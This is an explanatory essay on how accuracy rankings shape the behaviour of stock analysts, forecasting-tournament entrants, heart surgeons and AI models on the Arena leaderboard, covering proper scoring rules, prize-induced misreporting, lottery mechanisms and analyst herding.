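# How published accuracy rankings change the behavior of those being ranked

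## What a published accuracy ranking is and why the ranked care

An accuracy ranking is a published ordering of people, organizations or systems by how often, or how closely, their results match a standard. The standard can be an event (such as a company earning what an analyst forecast), a death rate, or a user's verdict on two answers. These rankings help buyers who cannot judge expertise themselves, such as a patient who has no good way to tell a skilled heart surgeon from a lucky one. They also give everyone on the list a reason to seek a higher rank. The ranked can do better work, or they can change what they report, which cases they take, when they act and which results they show.

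Much of the evidence on how accuracy rankings change behavior comes from four settings: Wall Street stock analysts, online forecasting tournaments, heart surgery in New York State, and Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. How those ranked can respond depends on what the ranking scores, who chooses the cases and what a high place brings. For example, a forecaster who may skip questions can protect a score by skipping the hard ones, while a surgeon can avoid a hard case only by turning a patient away.

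### Stock analysts: a poll, and awards for results

Sell-side analysts work for brokers and investment banks. They publish earnings forecasts and buy or sell recommendations on the companies they follow, and their main clients are mutual funds, hedge funds and pension funds. In 1972 the magazine Institutional Investor began asking these clients which analysts had helped them most. The resulting list, the All-America Research Team, names the top three analysts and the runners-up in each industry, and researchers call the people on it All-Stars. The poll is now called Extel, and *A Resilient Year in America Equities Research* (DeLuca, 2025) covers its 54th year. In that edition 4,430 people at 1,705 firms voted, according to BofA Global Research (2026), and Extel gave more weight to voters whose firms generate more in trading commissions.

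An analyst can do well in this poll without forecasting well. *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* (Fang and Yasuda, 2013) points out that investors typically rank forecast accuracy and stock picking near the bottom of the dozen or so qualities they want in a star, and responsiveness near the top. Extel's *FAQ Page* advises analysts who want to rise to produce consistent high-quality research, build strong relationships with investors and be visible to companies. Brokers also campaign for votes. Before the 2026 poll, Morgan Stanley (2026) circulated a list of its analysts by industry and asked clients to consider giving them five-star votes. The All-America list is therefore an imperfect example of an accuracy ranking, but it is still useful because economists have studied it for decades and because analysts' forecasts are dated and recorded, so outsiders can score them.

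Two other sets of awards come closer to the definition. The Wall Street Journal's Best on the Street survey ranked analysts by the returns on their stock picks. In 2012, its 20th year, it named three winners in each of 44 industries from more than 2,000 analysts, according to the data provider FactSet (2012). The StarMine awards have separate categories for stock picking and earnings forecasts. According to the South China Morning Post's *StarMine awards rank analysts against their peers*, the forecast score used for the 2007 awards runs from 0 to 100, and the average analyst gets 50. An analyst can beat 50 only with estimates that are both significantly different from other people's and more accurate. Analysts and their employers choose which companies to cover, though both sets of awards require a minimum number of stocks.

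### What a high place pays

Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, obtained one leading bank's pay records for 1988 to 2005. Median analyst pay, in 2005 dollars, rose from about $398,000 in 1994 to $1.15 million in 2001, when most of it was bonus. All-Stars earned 61% more than unranked colleagues, after adjustment for the size of the companies they covered, the banking fees those companies brought in and several other traits.

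That 61% overstates what the title itself does, since the people who win it may be better paid anyway. When Groysberg and colleagues compared each analyst only with the same analyst in other years, gaining or losing the title went with a 16% change in pay. (The smaller figure may understate things a little. Analysts who hold the title year after year rarely lose it, so a premium for long standing would not show up in this comparison.)

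They found no link between analysts' pay and the accuracy of their earnings forecasts, whichever measure of accuracy they used. The bank's research director said of forecast accuracy, "I have never tracked it." But accuracy did matter for keeping the job. Analysts who left for a lower-status employer or disappeared from the forecast database had made larger errors than others covering the same stocks.

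The bank was paying mostly for the favor of clients, who reward useful research by sending trades, and so commissions, to the analyst's employer. Once the calculation included the number of votes an analyst received in the Institutional Investor poll, the All-Star title no longer predicted pay. Going from no votes to five or more, without making the list, was associated with a 46% rise in pay. With the Wall Street Journal's list, publication itself seems to have mattered. Groysberg and colleagues estimate that a 30% return on an analyst's buy recommendations raised pay by about 2%, while a place on the newspaper's list raised it by 16%, and that the raise came in the year the list appeared, not the year of the good picks.

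For *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) surveyed 365 analysts, about one in nine of those they approached. Of these, 83% called clients' votes very important to their career advancement, while 37% said the same of the Institutional Investor ranking. They rated accurate forecasts among the least important influences on their pay. One interviewee called the ranking "your external stamp of approval" and said it helped in getting meetings with company executives and bargaining with one's own employer.

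It is less clear how far this extends beyond the top banks. Groysberg and colleagues found similar results at a second high-status bank, but they warn against applying them to smaller brokers. Kucheev, Ruiz and Sorensson (2015), in *Star sell-side analysts listed by Institutional Investor, The Wall Street Journal*, cite research indicating that many Wall Street firms use StarMine's rankings in setting pay, which would give accuracy a larger role than the bank's records suggest.

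### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus and Good Judgment, participants assign probabilities to future events, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, and the platform scores those forecasts once the answer is known. Participants choose which questions to answer from those the platform decides to run.

The scoring relies on a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they truly believe. Some sensible-looking formulas don't qualify, such as an example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* where the score equals the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. This formula rewards exaggeration, because someone who knows that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six can expect 0.72 points for saying 17% and 0.80 for saying 5%.

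The Brier score, which Good Judgment uses, does not. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has an 80% chance:

- Saying 80% costs 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, which averages 0.16.
- Saying 90% costs 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry, which averages 0.17.

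A forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, which is also proper. A forecaster's Peer score on a question is the average difference between that forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. A skipped question counts as zero. The sum over all questions sets the tournament rank, and each participant with a positive sum gets a share of the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum, so doubling one's total earns four times the money. Prize pools can be as modest as the $5,000 Metaculus advertised for its Metaculus Cup. Metaculus also awards gold medals to the top 1% of a tournament, silver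 to the next 1% and bronze to the 3% after that, according to its *Medals FAQ*.

The company Good Judgment grew out of a research project that won a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The project named roughly the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together, and the company sells their forecasts. The superforecaster title and the Metaculus medals are rank rewards, benefits that depend on a forecaster's position relative to others and not on the score itself. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but doing so won't necessarily give them the best chance of a high rank.

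### New York's heart surgery reports

In 1990 New York State's health department published death rates for each hospital that performed coronary bypass surgery, the operation that routes blood around a blocked heart artery. The newspaper Newsday sued for individual surgeons' death rates and won, and those became public in 1991. Hospitals have to report every bypass operation, so they cannot leave out the failures, but they and their surgeons have some choice in which patients they accept. A low death rate can help a surgeon's reputation and bring referrals, and a high one can prompt questions from the hospital or the state.

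A raw death rate would penalize surgeons who take the sickest patients, so the state uses risk adjustment to correct the rate for how difficult the cases were. Its statisticians estimate from patient records how age, heart function and other conditions affect the chance of dying. They add up the estimated chances for each surgeon's patients to get an expected number of deaths. The observed-to-expected ratio is the actual number of deaths divided by the expected number.

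Suppose surgeon A operates on 200 fairly healthy patients, with 4 expected deaths under the model and 5 actual ones. Surgeon B operates on 200 sicker patients, with 10 expected deaths and 8 actual ones. A has the lower raw death rate, 2.5% against 4%, but B does better after risk adjustment, because A's ratio of actual to expected deaths is 5/4, or 1.25, and B's is 8/10, or 0.8. The state multiplies this ratio by the statewide death rate to get the rate it publishes. If the statewide rate were 3%, A's published rate would be 3.75% and B's 2.4%. Luck matters a good deal with so few deaths, since one fewer would have lowered A's ratio to 1.

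### Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous AI models and votes for the better one. Visitors therefore choose the test cases, while companies choose which models to enter and can try out versions privately before the public sees them. A high place brings publicity, and AI companies cite their Arena positions when they launch new models. Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, and these may not be the correct ones, so it too is only partly a ranking of accuracy.

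Arena turns millions of votes into one list using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a single strength score. The chance that one competitor beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If model A has strength 6 and model B has strength 2, A should win 6 votes in 8, or 75%. If model C has strength 1, A should beat C 6 times in 7, or about 86%, even if no visitor has ever seen the two side by side. The leaderboard can therefore rank models that have faced different opponents, but every model's place also depends on votes about other models.

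### Why the effect of a ranking is hard to measure

People who rank high differed from the rest before anyone ranked them, so simply comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of the ranking. Fang and Yasuda found that All-Stars' recommendations beat those of other analysts by up to 0.6% a month for investors who heard them early, and that the gap was nearly the same before the analysts won the title as afterwards. Researchers who looked only at the years after the win might have attributed the winners' existing advantage to the title.

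Comparing the same people before and after they win can also mislead, because winning depends partly on luck. Anyone who tops a list based on one year's results has probably had a lucky year, and will tend to do worse the next year without having changed anything. Groysberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which The Wall Street Journal's stars kept their status from one year to the next only about 20% of the time, against 70% for All-Stars. The same research found that the newspaper's stars went on to do worse than their unranked peers. Kucheev and colleagues report that short-term returns depend heavily on chance, which is a likelier explanation for the stars' later results than any effect of fame.

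A score can improve for good or bad reasons. Imagine a surgeon with 180 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 15% risk. The expected death rate is 2.4%. If the surgeon improves enough to halve every patient's risk, the rate falls to 1.2%. It falls further, to 1.0%, if the surgeon sends the 20 riskiest patients away without improving at all. Risk adjustment removes the reward for sending them away only to the extent that the model accounts for the risks the surgeon can see at the bedside.

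One way researchers can partly get around this is to use a comparison region. Heart surgery was getting safer across the United States when New York began to publish, so a fall in New York's death rate proves little by itself. If deaths fell by 1.0 percentage point in New York and by 0.6 in similar states without reports, the extra 0.4 is a fair first estimate of the reports' effect. This assumes that New York's death rate would have fallen as much as the other states' if it had not published reports.

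Another method is to compare analysts who just make the All-America list with those who fall a few votes short. The two groups are probably about equally good, so if their behavior diverges afterwards, the title is the likely cause. Economists have used this cutoff to study how stardom affects forecasts. The result applies to analysts near the cutoff and may not hold for those who win by a wide margin.

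US regulators created a natural experiment in 2000 when they barred companies from passing important information to favored analysts. If All-Stars did better because their title gave them access to executives, their lead should have shrunk after that, but Fang and Yasuda found no significant drop. They take this as evidence of skill. The test is weakened by the fact that the rule did not end private access. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, more than a decade later, analysts still rated private phone calls with management as their most useful form of contact.

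With any of these designs, a researcher who looks only at the published score cannot tell better work from gaming. It helps to measure something the ranking leaves out. For heart surgery, that means following everyone who has the disease, including the patients no surgeon was willing to operate on.

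## Why a prize for the most accurate forecaster can reward untruthful forecasts

Most forecasting competitions use a proper scoring rule, which rewards honesty, but give the prize to whoever has the best total score. The prize changes the incentive, because a contestant who cares only about winning will accept a worse expected score for a better chance of finishing first.

### How a prize for first place undoes a proper score

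*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters, call them Ann and Bob, compete on one question, and the one with the better Brier score wins. Ann thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, and Bob thinks it has a 90% chance. Suppose Bob reports honestly and Ann knows it.

- If Ann says 80%, Bob is closer whenever the event happens. Ann wins only if it doesn't happen, which by Ann's own estimate has a 20% chance.
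- If Ann says anything above 90%, such as 95%, Ann is closer whenever the event happens, and so has an 80% chance of winning.

Exaggerating quadruples Ann's chance of winning the prize. It also worsens Ann's expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18, but that matters only to someone whose pay depends on the score. If Bob expects Ann to exaggerate, Bob has a reason to forecast an even higher probability.

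The forecast most likely to win depends on what the others forecast, and a small lie can do better than an extreme one. In another of their examples, three forecasters predict a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly say 0.5, they tie and each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one says 0.49 while the others stay at 0.5, that forecaster wins whenever the number falls below 0.495, which is almost half the time. Saying 0 would win only a quarter of the time.

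A different scoring formula would not remove the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic competition, one where the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, can make honesty strictly better than every alternative in all circumstances. Once the others have made their forecasts on a yes-or-no question, any report from Ann leads to one of four results: she wins either way, only on a yes, only on a no, or never. But she can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must give her exactly the same chance of winning, and she will not always reduce that chance by misreporting her belief. The proof rules out a strict reward for honesty at every belief, but it doesn't show that contestants will report probabilities far from what they believe.

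At least one winner has deliberately departed from honest forecasting. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the US college basketball tournament, in which entrants submit up to two models that give probabilities for every possible pairing of teams. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, modeled both the games and rivals' likely submissions. Landgraf told Kaggle, "I searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five. A single win can't show that this works better than honest forecasting, since luck plays a large part in one tournament. Still, Witkowski and colleagues see two problems for the organizer. Entrants aim to win rather than to be accurate, and they put effort into studying each other that could have gone into studying the games.

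### Pulls toward the consensus and away from it

Professional forecasters also want clients and employers to think they are well informed, which can push them in the opposite direction. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model both motives in *The strategy of professional forecasting*.

Suppose everyone starts from a shared estimate that the economy will grow by 2%. One forecaster has private evidence that points to 4%. This evidence is as reliable as the shared estimate, so the honest forecast is 3%, halfway between the two. Clients never see the evidence, so once they know the actual growth rate, they judge how good the evidence was by working backwards from the forecast. If they assume the forecaster is honest, they will infer from a 3% forecast that the evidence pointed to 4%.

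But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and would look best informed if clients believed the evidence had pointed to exactly that. An honest forecaster whose evidence pointed to 3% would say 2.5%, so this forecaster says 2.5% too. Wanting a good reputation has moved the forecast toward the shared estimate, which is probably near the consensus in practice.

Leaning toward the shared estimate fools only clients who don't expect it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in equilibrium, where clients interpret forecasts correctly and no forecaster gains by switching strategy, forecasts no longer lean that way. But the desire to look like a good forecaster still makes forecasts less precise, so clients learn less than the forecasters know.

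A winner-take-all contest encourages forecasters to move away from the crowd. An honest forecast of 3% growth is the most likely to be right, but many rivals will forecast something close to it. Fewer will forecast 4%, so there are fewer people to beat if growth turns out that high. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with a very large number of contestants, forecasters balance these two considerations by giving their private evidence more weight than an honest forecast would, which here means forecasting above 3%.

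Forecasters competing for a prize can publish different forecasts even when they all hold the same beliefs. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models a market in which every forecaster knows the true probability of each outcome, and occasional users of forecasts choose whoever did best last time. Suppose growth has a 20% chance of being 1%, a 60% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 3%. A hundred forecasters compete for one prize, which goes to the closest forecast, with a random draw to settle ties. If they all say 2%, each has a 1% chance of winning. Anyone who switches to 3% alone has a 20% chance, so others will follow. The switching stops when 20 forecasters say 1%, 60 say 2% and 20 say 3%, because each then has a 1% chance again and nobody gains by moving.

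*Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Bennett, Geoum and Laster, describes forecasters whose pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on the publicity they bring their employer by being right. Those whose pay depends most on publicity depart furthest from the consensus. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and outright bias in a single model. Field data are needed to determine which incentive is stronger among working analysts.

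Aharoni, Einhorn and Zeng show in *Under-Weighting of Private Information by Top Analysts* that strong forecasters can stay close to the consensus while weak ones depart from it, the opposite of what one might expect. They model two analysts who care only about beating each other. Each may have private information about a company's earnings, and neither knows whether the other has any.

Suppose the public expects earnings of $2.00 a share, but an informed analyst knows that earnings are equally likely to fall anywhere from $1.70 to $2.70. The analyst's honest forecast is $2.20. If an uninformed rival forecasts $2.00, the honest forecast wins if earnings exceed $2.10, a 60% chance. A forecast of $2.01 wins if earnings exceed $2.005, almost a 70% chance. The analyst therefore has the best chance of winning with a forecast just above the rival's, which withholds most of what the analyst knows.

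This works less well against a rival with the same information. If that rival forecasts $2.20, an analyst who forecasts $2.01 wins only about 40% of the time. Aharoni and colleagues find that informed analysts understate what they know when the rival is probably uninformed, particularly if they dislike risk and would accept a tie with an equally informed rival. When the rival is probably informed, they may exaggerate instead. An uninformed analyst is then tempted to bluff by forecasting as if informed, and the informed one has to make a more extreme forecast to discourage bluffing.

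### Whether more questions solve the problem

One reply is that these distortions matter only in short contests, because luck evens out over many questions and forecasters who exaggerate should fall behind. Metaculus at one time planned to rely on this by giving contests enough questions, probably more than 20, to make the chance of winning by taking extreme positions negligible.

Twenty questions do seem to be enough to prevent one kind of distortion. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) find that when a very large number of entrants all have the same information, every entrant reports 0% or 100% on every question, in effect betting on one complete set of results. This requires more entrants than there are possible sets of results. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets, but 20 questions have over a million, and few contests have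 that many entrants. The proof doesn't cover smaller contests, so it doesn't show that entrants in them report honestly.

A second distortion, hedging, remains even when a contest has more questions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) describes this. A forecaster who is far ahead can improve their chance of winning by moving their forecasts toward everyone else's, much as a basketball team with a big lead runs down the clock. This lowers their expected score but also makes it less variable, which protects the lead.

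Suppose a contest has 30 questions. On each, the best forecaster knows one answer has an 80% chance of being right, while everyone else says 50%.

| Best forecaster's report | Expected Brier score per question | Likelier answers that must come true to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.16 | 20 of 30 | 97.4% |
| 65% (hedged) | 0.18 | 18 of 30 | 99.7% |

Hedging makes the forecasts worse and cuts the risk of losing by almost nine-tenths.

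Monroe and colleagues prove that in a setting like this, with one expert and competitors who know nothing, there is no equilibrium where everyone stays close to the truth, however many questions there are. In one of their examples, the true probabilities are 90%. With 32 or more questions, the expert does better by forecasting 70% on all of them than by staying within about 4 percentage points of the truth on average. Adding questions doesn't make the dishonesty fade, but it does reduce how much the expert gains from it. In the 80% example, an honest expert would have a better than 99.9% chance of winning with 100 questions, so hedging could add very little.

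They also find that two forecasters will both report close to their beliefs if each is unsure what the other will say and each has a realistic chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%. The largest possible gap between report and belief then shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the gap takes about 16 times as many questions. But a long contest also separates a slightly better forecaster from a slightly worse one, and the result no longer applies once the worse one has no realistic chance of winning.

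With more than two contestants, even a close race may not be enough to keep forecasts truthful. Each good forecaster has to beat the best of the others' scores, which will often be a lucky one. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that this brings back the incentive to exaggerate, and they note that winners of real competitions have done so. They suggest that organizers reveal less on the leaderboard while a contest is running, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to distort their forecasts.

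The prize formula therefore matters as well as the number of questions. Metaculus's current formula, which pays according to the square of a forecaster's total, rewards risk less than winner-take-all does, but it still rewards it. A sure total of 10 points gives a square of 100. An even chance of 19 points or nothing has a lower expected total, 9.5, but an average square of about 180.

### What strategic forecasts do to the crowd's average

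Organizers who only want a good combined forecast may not need each forecaster to be truthful. Witkowski and colleagues report that Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that a simple average of gamed forecasts can be more accurate than a simple average of truthful ones. Their result holds in a model where each forecaster has some public and some private information.

In the growth example, suppose that growth will be 4%, the shared estimate is still 2%, and many forecasters have private evidence scattered around 4%. Each honest forecast gives the shared estimate half the weight, so the average stays near 3% no matter how many people take part, because every forecast counts the same public information again. If a contest leads forecasters to put three-quarters of the weight on their private evidence, the average rises to 3.5%, which is closer to the truth even though each forecast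 is worse by itself.

The advantage depends on using a simple average. Witkowski and colleagues point out that modern methods of combining forecasts, such as averaging them and then moving the result further from 50%, consistently beat simple averages in practice and can use honest reports. An organizer who uses one of these methods has less reason to welcome gaming.

Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins when there are enough questions, even if the reports are far from honest. They add that this could fail if people spend time on strategy instead of on forecasting.

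### Choosing the winner by lottery

The impossibility theorem covers only deterministic competitions, so Witkowski and colleagues bring in chance. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, ELF, holds a lottery for the prize and gives better odds to forecasters who did better than the others. With *n* forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

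where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better.

In the example of Ann and Bob, Bob honestly forecasts 90%. If Ann forecasts 80% and the event happens, she scores 0.96 and Bob scores 0.99, so her chance of the prize is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.99), or 48.5%. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.36 and Bob scores 0.19, so her chance is 58.5%. The last column below averages her two chances, weighted by her belief that the event is 80% likely.

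| Ann's report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

The exaggeration that raised Ann's chance of winning from 20% to 80% in the ordinary contest now lowers it by about one percentage point. That chance now rises linearly with her own score, and her forecast can't affect Bob's score. She therefore has the best chance of winning when her expected score is highest, and under a proper scoring rule that means reporting what she believes.

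ELF's drawback is that luck mostly decides who wins. Even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning is at most twice what it would be in an equal draw, or 2% in a field of 100. Adding questions doesn't raise this limit, because ELF averages the chances across them. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no truthful competition can pick the better forecaster more often than ELF does. They also show that lotteries of this kind can't reward accuracy as measured by the logarithmic rule, which Metaculus uses, because its penalties have no upper limit.

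A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Better forecasters win more of them, so the best forecaster's chance of the prize approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows. Organizers can also rank everyone by the number of lotteries won. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if forecasters believe the questions are independent, which would not be true of ten questions about the same election. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends I-ELF to forecasts made round after round. Forecasters still do best by being honest, and over time the system's own forecasts become about as accurate, on average, as those of the best forecaster.

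Lotteries also need many questions to find a top forecaster. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the number grows in proportion to *n* log *n* under ELF, but only to log *n* in an ordinary contest with honest entrants. Going from 100 forecasters to 1,000 would multiply the number of questions by 15 under ELF and by 1.5 in the ordinary contest. In 2021, Rafael Frongillo and colleagues proposed a compromise that adds random noise when selecting the winner. It keeps the slower growth but makes forecasters only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, and they think the reliance on chance is one important reason.

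### Scoring forecasters against their best peers

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a mechanism without a lottery, called WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"). They attribute much of the problem to the noise in yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A forecaster who said 6% gets a very poor Brier score of 0.88, while one who said 90% gets an excellent 0.01. WOMAC instead scores each forecast against an estimate of the true probability.

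In the version they prefer, the organizer compares each forecaster with the most accurate 5% or so of the others, as ranked by their ordinary scores. The organizer averages those top peers' forecasts on each question, and the forecaster's score is the squared distance from that average. If the average was 4%, the forecaster who said 6% gets a nearly perfect 0.0004, and the one who said 90% gets 0.74. The forecaster with the lowest total wins.

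Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty would be an equilibrium if organizers could score forecasts against the true probabilities, given certain assumptions about forecasters' beliefs and errors. They also prove that scoring against a less noisy benchmark identifies the best forecaster more often. They have not proved that honesty is the best strategy under WOMAC, because it scores forecasts against only an estimate of the true probabilities. The theorem of Witkowski and colleagues also applies to WOMAC, since it is a deterministic competition.

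Contestants may try to predict their peers instead of the event. Srinivasan and colleagues answer that the benchmark comes only from peers whose forecasts matched real outcomes, so a forecaster can expect it to be close to the truth. This answer is weaker for a forecaster who knows something the top peers don't. If those peers average 10% and the forecaster correctly says 95%, the forecaster gets a poor score of 0.72 even when the event happens. Forecasters who expect this have a reason to stay near the consensus.

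WOMAC measured skill better than ordinary scoring in tests on two sets of past forecasts. The larger set came from a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten and covered 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. Srinivasan and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the questions, scored everyone on them with both WOMAC and ordinary scoring, and checked how well each predicted people's ordinary Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC predicted them substantially better. The tests can't show whether WOMAC would make people more honest, because the forecasters didn't know they would be scored this way.

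## Herding and bold forecasts among analysts and AI developers

Forecasters have a reason to stay near the consensus if they want to look well informed, but a reason to depart from it if they want to win a prize. Stock analysts have both motives because they want to keep their jobs and win titles. Economists who study analysts' earnings forecasts have found signs of both, though they disagree about which is stronger overall.

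### Junior analysts and the consensus

Analysts early in their careers take a risk when their forecasts differ from the consensus. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) compared analysts' forecasts with what later happened to their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than veterans to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold ones, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An inaccurate forecast near the consensus is therefore safer for a junior analyst than an equally inaccurate one far from it. Consistent with this, junior analysts deviated less from the consensus than veterans did, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

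*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classifies an earnings forecast as bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and as herding otherwise. If the consensus is $2.00 a share and the analyst last forecast $2.05, then $2.15 and $1.90 are bold and $2.02 is herding. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record of accuracy or a larger employer, and less likely if they followed many industries.

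Bold forecasts were also more accurate than herding ones. The analysts who broke away probably had better information, so this doesn't show that a typical analyst could become more accurate just by being bolder. But Clement and Tse also found that revisions in herding forecasts were more closely related to the remaining errors than revisions in bold forecasts were, which suggests that herding analysts had held back part of what they knew.

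### Similar forecasts without herding

Two analysts who read the same company report may forecast the same earnings without either copying the other. To identify herding, researchers have to show that analysts moved toward the consensus even though their own information pointed elsewhere, and nobody else can see that information.

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) tests for herding and exaggeration by checking whether actual earnings fall above or below each forecast. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 and an analyst believes, based on her information, that earnings are equally likely to be above or below $2.20. If she herds and forecasts $2.10, earnings will beat her forecast more than half the time. If she exaggerates and forecasts $2.30, earnings will fall short more than half the time. Bernhardt and colleagues combine forecasts above the consensus with forecasts below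 it, so that general optimism or pessimism cancels out.

They found that analysts exaggerate, systematically overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information, as they would in a winner-take-all contest. Bold forecasts can still be more accurate. If the consensus is $2.00 and earnings come in at $2.20, an analyst who exaggerated to $2.30 has half the error of one who stayed at $2.00. The finding is also compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, because junior analysts could exaggerate less than veterans even if analysts exaggerate on average.

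Other researchers have found evidence that analysts do herd. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokers, which tend to leave fewer analysts covering a stock. In the theory behind its test, a fall in the number of analysts makes their forecasts spread out if they want to match each other, and bunch together if they want to differ. It found strong evidence of an incentive to herd. Jegadeesh and Kim, in *Do Analysts Herd?*, also found herding, but in buy and sell recommendations instead of earnings forecasts. Stock prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved toward it, as if investors expected analysts to follow one another.

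Some apparent herding comes from the choice of test. Clements (2017), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, shows that common tests will give a positive result for herding even when forecasters differ only because of random noise. A forecast that is too high by chance one month will probably be closer to the average the next, and in a test based on revisions, that shift can look like imitation.

The choice of test can change whether currency forecasters appear to herd. Allayioti and Garratt's *Herding in the foreign exchange market* applies several tests to forecasts for nine currencies from 1995 to 2024. A test based on revisions suggested herding in 86% of cases when it used the current consensus, which includes forecasts others made at the same time, but in only 44% when it used an earlier consensus. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and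 exaggeration more often than herding in the rest. For earnings forecasts, there is fairly good evidence that junior analysts stay closer to the consensus than veterans, but whether analysts as a whole stay too close remains unsettled.

### Analysts who fall behind

An analyst who is doing badly halfway through the year can't catch up by making the same forecasts as everyone else. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang used quarterly earnings forecasts from 1991 to 2007 to test whether such analysts become bolder. They treated each analyst as competing against others in the industry for the All-Star title and against colleagues for a share of the bonus pool.

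Nobody publishes standings for these contests at mid-year, so Yin and Zhang estimated them from analysts' accuracy. Among the analysts covering a company, the smallest error scores 1, the largest scores 0, and the others fall in between. If errors range from 2 to 12 cents, an analyst who missed by 4 cents scores 0.8. Yin and Zhang combined these scores across companies, giving larger companies more weight, and checked whether each analyst made bold forecasts more often in the second half of the year than in the first.

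Across 52,022 observations, analysts with low scores were more likely to turn bolder. The top-ranked analyst's odds of turning bolder were about 17% lower than the bottom-ranked analyst's in the industry contest, and 27% lower in the contest among colleagues. These differences are modest. If the bottom-ranked analyst had a 50% chance of turning bolder, the top-ranked one would have a 45% chance in the industry contest and a 42% chance in the contest among colleagues.

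Yin and Zhang expected the effect to grow as the end of the year approached. They cite research on professional basketball which found that losing teams attempted three-pointers, a riskier kind of shot, on about 20% of their shots in the first three quarters and about 33% with three minutes left. To test their prediction, Yin and Zhang repeated the analysis with standings from different points in the year, including both rankings at once. The table shows their estimates as the gap in odds between top-ranked and bottom-ranked analysts.

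| Standings at the end of | Top-ranked analyst's lower odds of turning bolder, industry contest | Same, contest among colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1% (not statistically significant) | 20% |
| June | 15% | 25% |
| September | 25% | 26% |

The industry effect grew clearly, while the other barely changed after June. The effect also appeared mainly where winning mattered more, among analysts with less than the median experience but not among the rest, and in years of high market activity but not in quiet ones. At the bank Groysberg and colleagues studied, an analyst near the top of the pay scale earned about 2.5 times as much as one near the bottom in 1990, a quiet year, and 6.1 times as much in 2000, a busy one. Junior analysts may therefore herd more in general but react more strongly when they fall behind, although the difference between the experience groups was only borderline statistically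 significant.

Bold forecasts from analysts who are behind also carry less information. Yin and Zhang scored analysts' relative accuracy from 0 to 1. Going from no bold forecasts to all bold forecasts was associated with a gain of 0.031 for analysts in the top half of their industry at mid-year, compared with 0.012 for those in the bottom half.

To check whether this simply means that the bottom half are worse forecasters, Yin and Zhang looked at changes from the second half of one year to the first half of the next, when a new contest has begun. The gains were almost the same, at 0.033 and 0.030. So it seems that analysts who are behind late in the year make some bold forecasts to catch up, not because they have learned something. These forecasts didn't make them less accurate on average, but investors who treat every bold forecast as a sign of new information will be misled.

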